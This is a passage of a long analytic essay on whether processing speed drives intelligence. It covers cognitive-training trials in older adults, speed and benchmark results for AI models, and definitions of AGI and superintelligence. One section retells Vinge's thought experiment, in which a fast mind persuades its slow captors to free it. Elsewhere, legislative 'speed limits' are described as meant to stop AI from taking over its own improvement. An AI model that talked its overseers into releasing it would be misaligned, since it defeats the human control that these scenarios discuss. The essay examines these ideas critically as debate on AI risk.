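| Memory | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.26 |

Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted and essentially nothing else. The speed group's advantage on the speed test was still 0.87 after two years and 0.76 after five, but their reasoning never benefited. If the training had increased speed in general, and b were even 0.3, reasoning should have improved by about 0.4 units, which the researchers could hardly have missed with around 700 people in each group. *The ACTIVE Cognitive Training Interventions and Trajectories of Performance Among Older Adults*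 (Jones, Marsiske and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,659 participants for five years and found that reasoning training reduced age-related change, while speed training did not.

However, the training probably did not make people faster in general. The speed test closely resembled the training, since it measured the shortest display from which a person could identify and locate objects. The trial also measured everyday speed with tasks such as responding to road signs, looking up a telephone number and finding food on a crowded shelf. On that measure, the speed group stayed within 0.02 units of the untrained group each time they were tested. The trial is therefore good evidence that this kind of practice does not improve reasoning, but weak evidence about what a real increase in processing speed would do.

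A later trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Training* (Wolinsky, Vander Weg and colleagues, 2013), found somewhat broader effects. It assigned 681 people aged 50 and over either to speed training or, for comparison, to computerised crossword puzzles. Speed training improved scores by 0.32 to 0.58 standard deviations on the trained test, and by 0.20 to 0.35 on others such as matching symbols to digits and joining numbered dots in order. All of these tests reward quick work, so they cannot show whether anyone reasoned better.

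### The dementia result

*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) linked 2,021 participants in the ACTIVE trial to American health-insurance records. Some of those who completed at least eight training sessions had been randomly chosen for extra "booster" sessions 11 and 35 months after the trial began. In the speed group, 105 of the 264 people who had boosters (40%) later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 239 of 491 (49%) in the untrained group.

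The researchers compared the groups with hazard ratios, which divide the rate of new diagnoses in one group by the rate in another:

| Comparison with the untrained group | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed training with boosters | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Speed training without boosters | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.27 |
| Everyone assigned to speed training | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
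| Everyone assigned to reasoning training | 0.88 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Everyone assigned to memory training | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.02 |

The comparison for everyone assigned to speed training was not significant, and its hazard ratio was almost the same as those for reasoning and memory training. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Baptiste Leurent, a statistician at University College London, pointed out that the booster groups excluded people who had dropped out of training, who may have been less healthy, while the untrained group included everyone. He also noted that the booster result was one of six such comparisons and that the researchers did not correct for this. If training had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be about 26%.

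A fairer comparison is between people in the speed group whom the researchers randomly chose for boosters and those who were eligible but not chosen. The hazard ratio for this comparison was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.00), so the evidence that boosters helped is borderline. The preregistered plan did not mention boosters, an omission that Coe and colleagues describe as an oversight. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the training.

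Even if the benefit is real, it is not evidence of higher g. Training could delay a dementia diagnosis by slowing a disease or helping people cope with its early effects, without improving their reasoning. The benefit also may not have come from faster processing. Unlike the memory and reasoning courses, the program trained people to divide their attention and adjusted its difficulty to each person. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) suggests that this adaptive design may explain the result, but notes that the mechanism needs further study.

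### What would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need a treatment that makes people faster on tasks they have not practised, including inspection time and choice reaction time. If a drug made people faster by 0.2 standard deviations, about 240 people would have to take untimed reasoning tests both on the drug and on a placebo. A fully causal correlation of 0.5 between speed and intelligence implies that the drug would immediately raise their scores by 1.5 IQ points. If scores did not rise and the confidence interval excluded a gain of that size, speed could not have the implied immediate effect.

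A rise in reasoning scores would be harder to interpret, because a drug that makes people faster may also make them more alert. Researchers could test several doses and check whether larger gains in speed came with larger gains in reasoning. They could also look for a treatment that improves attention without shortening simple reaction times. If that treatment raised reasoning scores just as much, attention would be the more likely cause.

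Neither design would test the idea that speed builds intelligence over years of learning. To test that, researchers would have to make some children faster for years and then compare their reasoning with that of children given a placebo. No nicotine patch or training course has yet produced a lasting, general increase in speed, so the evidence for this version of the theory comes only from observational studies of child development.

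## Speed and ability in AI systems

Engineers can change the speed of an AI model and nothing else, an experiment that is impossible with people. A large language model consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Faster chips do the same calculations in less time, so the model gives the same kind of answers sooner.

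### The same model at two speeds

Willison (2025) describes in a blog post how Awni Hannun ran an open model called Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop computers. Hannun reported "no loss in quality" at about 15 tokens a second, so a text of 3,500 tokens took nearly four minutes. Hardware five times as fast would produce it in about 47 seconds. The model would get the same score on an untimed test at either speed, apart from chance variation in its answers.

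The comparison is fair only if the weights stay the same. Companies can also speed up a model by storing its weights less precisely, which may make its answers worse. Kimi K2 Thinking's developers had already trained it to work with low-precision weights, so Hannun did not have to compress it further.

Running a trained model faster does not make it reason better on an untimed test. This does not settle the question for people, because speed could help a brain in ways that do not apply to a trained model. In Salthouse's theory, slow people lose early results, but a slow model can refer back to everything it has written so far, up to a fixed length. A quick child might also learn more over the years, but a faster model would not, because its weights do not change as it answers questions.

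*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates the difference in memory. People and AI models searched a set of boxes for hidden objects and lost points for reopening boxes they should have ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering what they had done. The models always had the record, yet several had trouble using the information in front of them and scored close to zero on the harder picture version.

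### Why the human correlation need not carry over

In people, the same genes or the same state of health can affect both speed and reasoning, and nobody sets a person's speed separately. The company that runs an AI model does set its speed, by choosing the hardware. Suppose that three models have these test scores and output speeds:

| Model | Test score | Tokens per second, same hardware for all | Tokens per second, faster hardware for the large model |
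|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Medium | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Large | 60 | 40 | 160 |

When the models run on the same hardware, speed and score correlate at −1, because the larger models score higher but need more calculations for each token. If the company moves the large model to chips four times as fast, the correlation becomes +0.5, although no model's score has changed. A correlation across models therefore depends partly on business decisions, such as which chips run each model.

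A model's speed depends on its design as well as its size. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. According to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, the model produces 78.1 tokens a second.

Output speed is also only one measure of how fast a model is. The time a model takes over a task is roughly

time = delay before the first token + number of tokens / tokens per second.

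Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of services that run AI models, measures the time to the first token separately from the time to the first token the user can see, because the two can differ by tens of seconds. *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025) measured how long models took to answer or paraphrase 660 multiple-choice questions, and found that models with more tokens per second did not necessarily finish sooner.

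Models can differ more in how many tokens they generate than in how fast they generate them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 thinking tokens per question, while Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775. At 78 tokens a second, the first would take less than three seconds and the second almost three minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more accurate, with 98% of its answers right compared with 93%. Companies count tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

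The models that generate text fastest are not usually the most able. In one 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 had the highest output speeds, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest intelligence scores. In a later edition, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest for intelligence, while GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra finished a task fastest, both on settings that limit the amount of reasoning.

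In studies of mathematical problem-solving, the relationship between speed and ability depends on how speed is measured. *DOoM* (2025) tested models on olympiad problems in mathematics and physics. Scores correlated at 0.71 with the number of tokens a model generated and at 0.50 with its processing speed, but some accurate models were slow and some fast ones did badly. The 0.50 correlation is similar in size to the one between four-choice reaction time and intelligence in the Scottish studies, but this is probably a coincidence, since a model's speed depends on the hardware it runs on.

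Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted van der Linden's model of speed and ability, replacing response time with the length of an AI model's reasoning. They tested more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Ability correlated strongly and negatively with "speed", which here means brief reasoning rather than fast hardware, and the correlation was stronger for harder sets. The result is therefore closer to Gonthier's finding that, among students with no time limit, those who spent longer on each matrix problem scored higher. It does not really contradict the reaction-time findings in people.

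Long reasoning did not guarantee success. On a set of 30 problems, one Qwen model solved 14, averaging 8,333 tokens of reasoning, and another solved 15, averaging 5,168. Some models seem to be wordy whatever the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 14 open models on four reasoning tests and found that models using more text for a given amount of work on one test tended to do so on the others.

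Reaction-time tasks have a further problem when used to compare people with machines, because tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for a model. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people were most accurate on questions about pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The models got 83% of the picture questions right and 98% of the mathematical ones. Across 19 kinds of question, the models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate (a correlation of −0.64). A quick picture task could therefore measure whether a model can make out the picture rather than how fast it processes information.

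Reasoning tokens are not a reliable substitute for reaction time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared how long people took to respond to made-up words with how many reasoning tokens two models used on the same items. The two measures were not significantly correlated for DeepSeek-R1. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the correlations were positive but not consistent across the study's two experiments.

### Speed in a definition of AGI

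In the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, speed's tenth of the total score comes from ten tasks worth one percentage point each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned points on the same three:

| Task | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual search | Find every x in a passage | 0 | 0 |
| Perceptual comparison | Find the mismatched names in two lists | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | Read a passage and explain a word in it | 1 | 1 |
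| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | Calculate 9 × 10 × 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple reaction | Say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Choice reaction | Answer L or R according to an arrow's direction | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | Find the one character that differs between two strings | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison | Choose the larger of two numbers | 0 | 0 |
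| Pointer use | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse | 0 | 0 |

A model earns a point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends thinking counts against it. A slow answer on the inspection task loses the point, unlike in the psychologists' inspection-time task.

The two models scored 3 for different reasons. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it could not do several of the tasks. GPT-5 could process both but was slow at some tasks. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) write that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics but slower at some tasks with sound, pictures or a computer screen. It sometimes reasoned at length about things that needed little thought. Because each point is all or nothing, the score does not show whether GPT-5 was nearly fast enough.

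Speed made little difference to the totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Without it, GPT-4 would score 24 out of 90, which is still 27%, and GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%. If speed counted for half the total, GPT-4 would score 28% and GPT-5 would score 45%.

The definition does matter for a hypothetical model with full marks on everything except speed. It would score 90% on slow hardware, and so not be AGI, but 100% on hardware fast enough to pass all ten speed tasks, even though its answers would be no better. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably defend this, since they define AGI as matching an educated adult, and a system that takes an hour to return a greeting does not. But they include speed because it is part of the human profile, which does not show that speed makes a machine better at reasoning.

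They accept that unequal weights could also be reasonable, and they warn that the total score could mislead, so they recommend publishing a model's whole profile with it. Their example is a system that scores 90% but cannot store new memories, which they compare to a person with amnesia. The slow model above would also score 90%, but its owner might be able to speed it up by buying better chips.

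In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He replaces it with the generalised mean

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where each s is a score between 0 and 1. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

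This penalty has little to do with speed. GPT-5's geometric mean, calculated from the current scores, is about 15%. Full marks for speed would raise it only to 17%, while a score of 30% instead of 0 for storing memories would raise it to 54%. The figures also depend on the arbitrary value that Fourati substitutes for zeros, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. He uses one in a million. If he had used one in a hundred, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%.

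Both sets of scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website in August 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, particularly on images, but the published figures don't show whether they have improved on the speed tasks.

### Thinking time and accuracy

Speed matters more when there is a deadline, because a model can then use at most

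thinking tokens = tokens per second × seconds available.

A model can generate 1,800 tokens in two minutes at 15 tokens a second, and about 9,400 at 78 tokens a second. On the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' study, Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 6,600 thinking tokens on its high-effort setting. Generating them would take 85 seconds at the higher speed and more than seven minutes at the lower one, so a slow copy of the model would have to cut its reasoning short to meet a two-minute limit. Salthouse's limited-time mechanism therefore applies to machines.

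How much a faster model gains depends on how much the extra thinking helps. Kelly and colleagues measured this by running models at different levels of effort. Their questions came in groups of four similar versions, and a model passed a group only if it answered every version correctly four times, making 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows the percentage of groups that models passed:

| Model and questions | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
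|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all questions | 35.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all questions | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, all questions | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, all questions | 63.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, mathematics and rule-following | 55.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, vision | 66.8 | 69.9 |

Extra thinking almost eliminated Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes in mathematics and rule-following but hardly improved its vision. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. More reasoning presumably cannot recover a detail that the model did not detect in the image.

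The 16-answer requirement magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers but by 29.4 on whole groups. Even at low effort, models could nearly always answer at least one question in a group correctly, so on these easy questions thinking mainly made them more consistent. On harder problems, thinking may determine whether a model can find the answer at all. Khoja and Hiscott note that by 2025 the best models could reach gold-medal scores in mathematics and programming olympiads by thinking for hours.

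More thinking also brings diminishing returns. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of the groups with no thinking and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort achieved 78% of that improvement, which implies a pass rate of about 37%. Doubling a model's speed could therefore help a great deal if it has little time to think, but would mostly bring the same answer sooner if it already has plenty.

Reasoning can make a model's answers worse. Haznitrama and colleagues gave four models a text version of Raven's matrices with reasoning switched on and off. When the models chose among eight options, they did better without reasoning (p = 0.021). The researchers think that long chains of reasoning led the models to focus on the wrong options. Results were mixed when the models wrote the answer themselves or worked from pictures. Four models are too few to support a general rule, but on multiple-choice text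 tasks like this one, a faster model would gain nothing by using its speed to reason for longer.

### General factors across AI models

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. Researchers have applied factor analysis to these scores, with models in place of people:

| Study | Models in the analysis | Variance that the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 66% |
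| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 75% |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. In people, Deary estimates that g explains 40 to 50% of the variance in a typical battery, so the general factor looks stronger in machines. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, to the scores of models released up to 2025.

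Part of that strength comes from the choice of models. A sample that mixes old and new models is like a sample of children of different ages, in which the older children are better at everything. Krakauer found that release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on a test of school arithmetic and 72% on a test of advanced science. Even if nothing else linked these tests, the shared trend would make them correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. Removing the trend reduced the general factor's share from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains some of the factor's strength, but far from all of it.

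Other causes have no clear equivalent in human studies. Developers train their models on much the same internet text and try to improve scores on well-known tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite research showing that models' abilities correlate closely with the amount of computation used to train them. This amount is the total calculation done, not its speed, although faster chips let a company do more training in the same time.

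The factor may also mean something different in machines. Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement", meaning what models have learned, describes it better than "intelligence", and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning. In people, scores on Raven's matrices correlate well with other tests. Among the handful of models Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but the result is a reason not to assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

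These analyses used only accuracy scores, so they do not show whether speed loads on the general factor. Researchers could add tokens per second, but its loading would change whenever companies moved their models to different hardware. A more informative study would run every model on the same chips and record both its output speed and the time it took to finish each task. Even then, a high loading would not mean that faster hardware makes a model more able.

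## Definitions of superintelligence that rest on speed

Some well-known definitions of superintelligence include a mind that thinks no better than a person but much faster, even though running an AI model on faster chips just produces the same answers sooner. How much such a mind could achieve depends on whether extra time can make up for limits in how it thinks.

### Vinge's fast mind

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for superhuman intelligence that consists of fast thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, Vinge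 argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would lead the masters to free them.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he found it hard to say exactly what more it involved. His example was a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to ..." At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but Vinge evidently didn't expect them to produce any such insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

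The example relies on intuition, and dogs also lack language and writing, which people use to build on earlier discoveries. But time alone was not enough for people either, since humans with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing.

Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge gives speed a larger role. He attributes the human advantage over other animals to our ability to try things out in our heads, which lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. This seems to conflict with the dog example, since here greater speed separates us from other animals. The two passages are consistent if imagination is a new method and the speed is its result.

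Vinge also expected a fast mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times normal speed would be tens of thousands of years of its own. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, or a day or two of outside time at that speed.

### Bostrom's three forms

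In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from science to dealing with other people. This definition doesn't mention speed, but he denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. By that standard, a brilliant mind too slow to converse in real time would also fall short in at least one field.

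His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, describes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for an online reading group, explains them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

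Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, specifies a "typical human mind" in its definition. The choice of mind matters because a fast copy of Einstein would presumably discover far more than an equally fast copy of an average physics student.

Bostrom's general definition requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whether a speed superintelligence meets it depends on the test's time limit. It would beat everyone on a speed test, but with no time limit it would do only as well as the human mind it resembles. Most real tests fall between these cases. For instance, the usual 40 minutes for the advanced version of Raven's matrices would feel like 76 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. It would probably solve every problem that a patient person could ever solve,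 but no others.

Bostrom grants that each form is better at some tasks. A collective, for example, does well when many members can work on separate parts of a problem at once. The summary calls this a form's direct reach. But he argues that the three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. For a speed superintelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. A human-like mind running a million times faster does a thousand years of AI research in nine hours.
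2. It uses the results to design a mind that thinks better than any human.
3. The new mind does the tasks that the first one could not.

Bostrom's argument requires that the first mind already be capable of doing the research, given time, and that the research depend mainly on thinking rather than on waiting for experiments. A sped-up dog could not do the research, so the argument is compatible with Vinge's example.

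Readers of the summary debated whether more thinking brings proportionally more discovery. One estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the difficulty of organising science and spreading its results. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who works on graphene said that each experiment in the field had to be harder than the last.

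The estimate is informal, but the two explanations have different implications for a fast mind. If organisation is the problem, one fast mind has an advantage over a million ordinary ones because it does not have to coordinate with anybody. If discoveries keep getting harder, the fast mind will face the same rising difficulty as everyone else, only sooner.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes a speed multiple in his definition of "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats the definition from an earlier essay. Under this definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at "roughly 10–100x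 human speed", although slow software or the physical world may limit that speed.

The definition therefore combines all three of Bostrom's forms. Running more copies is not interchangeable with running each copy faster. Suppose a problem would take a person ten years because each step depends on the one before. One copy would need a year at ten times human speed and about five weeks at a hundred times. A million copies would be no faster than one unless they found a way to divide the work.

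Bostrom's 1998 estimate of the brain's processing power illustrates the same distinction between total power and serial speed, the speed of a single line of thought. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each connection is slow, but the total is large because so many work at once. A computer could match that total with a much higher or lower serial speed.

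Amodei does not seem to treat 10–100x as a precise threshold. Later in the same essay he imagines a "country of geniuses" made up of AI systems, and says in a single sentence that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people and that the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) introduces powerful AI simply as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He would probably worry almost as much about a system that had all the other properties but ran at only five times human speed.

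### Definitions in campaigns and laws

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory, quotes the statement's explanatory note, which describes systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description does not mention speed.

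"Outperform" could include being faster. Suppose a system gives answers as good as the best expert's in every field, but in a second instead of a week. It would equal the experts if judged on the quality of each answer, but far outperform them if judged on a week's output. A law based on this wording would have to specify how long the people and the system may take.

Some supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence define it by its consequences. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry says that it would "by definition" result in a power that people "could neither understand nor control". This definition doesn't depend on speed, so even a slow machine would be a superintelligence if nobody could control it.

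Legislative proposals often use measures that are easier to check. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory testing for models above a threshold of compute, which is the total amount of calculation and not its speed. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other risks arrive sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with "speed limits" on how fast the technology develops, rather than on how fast a model thinks. These limits are meant to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

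The US government now uses the term differently. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order's purpose is to replace the term "artificial intelligence". If officials come to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, the term will no longer indicate a particular level of ability or speed.

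### A formal measure in which time is free

Computer scientists have tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, the person or machine whose intelligence the formula measures.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce.
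- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a complicated one with 10, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one would score 0.100, while an agent that earns 0.4 in the simple one and full marks in the complicated one would score 0.051.

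Speed has no effect on the score because the agent and the environment take turns, and nothing happens in the environment while the agent decides what to do. An agent that thinks for a billion years before every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. By this measure, a speed superintelligence that makes the same choices as a person is as intelligent as that person.

This makes Υ an extreme power test. It is useful as an ideal, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The best possible agent by this measure would need unlimited computation, so no real machine could be that agent.

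### Measures that charge for time

In the 1970s, Leonid Levin defined a form of complexity that counts running time as well as length. For a piece of data x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the number of steps p takes)

where p is any program that produces x. A 100-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps has a cost of 140. A 110-bit program that produces the same data in 2²⁰ steps has a cost of 130, so the longer program is better. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program, and making it a million times longer costs about 20 bits.

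Kt measures time in computational steps, so a faster chip that runs the same steps in less time does not lower it. A better method can, because it needs fewer steps. Unlike K, Kt can be calculated, at least in principle.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe used a related measure in the "anytime" intelligence test they proposed in 2010. They designed it to work for very slow and very fast systems, and to let an examiner stop at any moment, with more time giving a more accurate score. The test starts with simple environments and short periods, then adapts to how well the system does. Their complexity measure accounts for the computing time an environment needs. The system's own speed also matters because the test runs in real time.

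Suppose two agents each need eight moves to learn the rules of a game, scoring 0 on those moves and 1 on every move after that. Ida makes one move a second and Karl makes one a minute. In a turn-based test, they score the same after the same number of moves. In a ten-minute test, Karl makes ten moves and averages 0.20, while Ida makes 600 and averages 0.99. If the test lasts a full day, Karl also averages 0.99. Speed therefore helps most when a timed test is short, and the advantage shrinks once both agents have had time to learn.

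Legg and Hutter's measure shows how well an agent chooses. A timed test shows how much it can achieve before a deadline, which a buyer might care about more, but combining the two in one score makes it impossible to tell a fast, mediocre agent from a slow, excellent one.

### A faster machine or a better method

Even an enormous increase in speed may not help much with problems that get harder quickly as they grow. Suppose someone has a set of objects and wants to know whether any combination of them weighs exactly 10 kilograms. The obvious method is to try every combination. Each new object doubles the number of combinations, so n objects require about 2ⁿ steps. A computer that can run 2⁴⁰ steps in a given time can handle 40 objects. A computer a million times faster can run about 2⁶⁰ steps in the same time, which is enough for only 60 objects.

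There is a better method:

1. Divide the objects into two equal groups.
2. List the total weight of every combination within each group.
3. Sort the lists and look for a total from one that makes exactly 10 kilograms with a total from the other.

This takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, ignoring the relatively few steps needed for sorting. The original computer can now handle 80 objects. Reaching 80 with the first method would require a computer about a trillion times faster.

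| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n with 2⁴⁰ steps | Largest n after a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 40 | 60 |
| 2^(n/2) | 80 | 120 |
| n² | About 1 million | About 1 billion |

At a billion steps a second, trying every combination of 80 objects would take about 38 million years. A million-fold speed-up would reduce that to 38 years. The better method would take about 18 minutes on the original machine, although it would need to store very long lists.

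The last row of the table shows that speed can be very valuable. When the number of steps grows only as the square of the problem's size, a machine a million times faster can solve problems a thousand times larger in the same time. Nobody knows how most intellectual problems compare with these examples. Checking a long document is probably closer to the last row, while searching for an original idea among countless combinations may be closer to the first.

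A fast mind might also discover the better method for itself. If a person would need ten years to think of dividing the objects into two groups, a mind running a million times faster would need about five minutes. This is a small example of what Bostrom calls indirect reach. But if a mind could never think of the idea, making it faster would only help it try more combinations.

### Could any general mind get there in the end?

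One argument for treating speed as the main difference between minds comes from the theory of computation. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could carry out, step by step, any program that a computer can. On this view, a superintelligence would be ahead of us only in how quickly it could calculate.

The argument is correct about following instructions, but the person still has to get the program from somewhere. In principle, they could try every possible program in order of length. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that are 1,000 bits long, and 1,000 bits is about the length of a short sentence. Searching a million times faster would help only as much as shortening the program by about 20 bits. The person would therefore need luck or insight to find the program, and insight is the ability in question.

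The argument also does not contradict Bostrom, who defined quality superintelligence by what people cannot do in practice. A person could in principle carry out a program with 10¹⁵ steps, but at one step a second it would take them about 32 million years.

The opposite view is that some minds would never become superintelligent, however fast they ran. The usual example is Vinge's dog. The argument from computation does not apply to a dog, because it cannot follow arbitrary written rules. People can, which suggests a threshold between dogs and people. But people still might not be able to understand everything that a better mind could, since a person could carry out every step of a program by hand without knowing what it was for.

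Tests of AI models provide some evidence that extra thinking overcomes some limits but not others. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, extra thinking helped one model a great deal with mathematics but very little with pictures.

### Is superintelligence just better equipment?

Some critics think "superintelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary thinking with better equipment. Proponents of the concept emphasise faster processing, larger memories and the ability to copy what a system has learned. The critics say these advantages only let a system do more of the same thing, as a crane does when it lifts heavier loads than a person can. They also argue that experts can explain their results to anyone with enough time and motivation, and that we would have no reason to call a machine's conclusions intelligent if they were impossible to explain even in principle.

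This is a fair description of speed superintelligence, defined as a human-like mind running on faster equipment. It is less convincing for quality superintelligence, because an answer can be easy to explain but practically impossible to find. Anyone could check a solution to the 80-object problem by adding up the weights, but trying every combination could take 38 million years. A machine could therefore be much better than us at finding answers even if we could understand all of them afterwards.

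If the critics replied that a better method is also equipment, almost any difference between minds would count as equipment, including the difference between a person and a dog, and we could no longer use the claim to judge how far a machine could surpass us. They are more convincing when they point out that a machine does not need a new kind of thinking to be dangerous.

### The case against a single scale

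All these definitions assume that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no good way to rank all minds on a single scale. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and any way of weighting the countless goals and environments is partly arbitrary.

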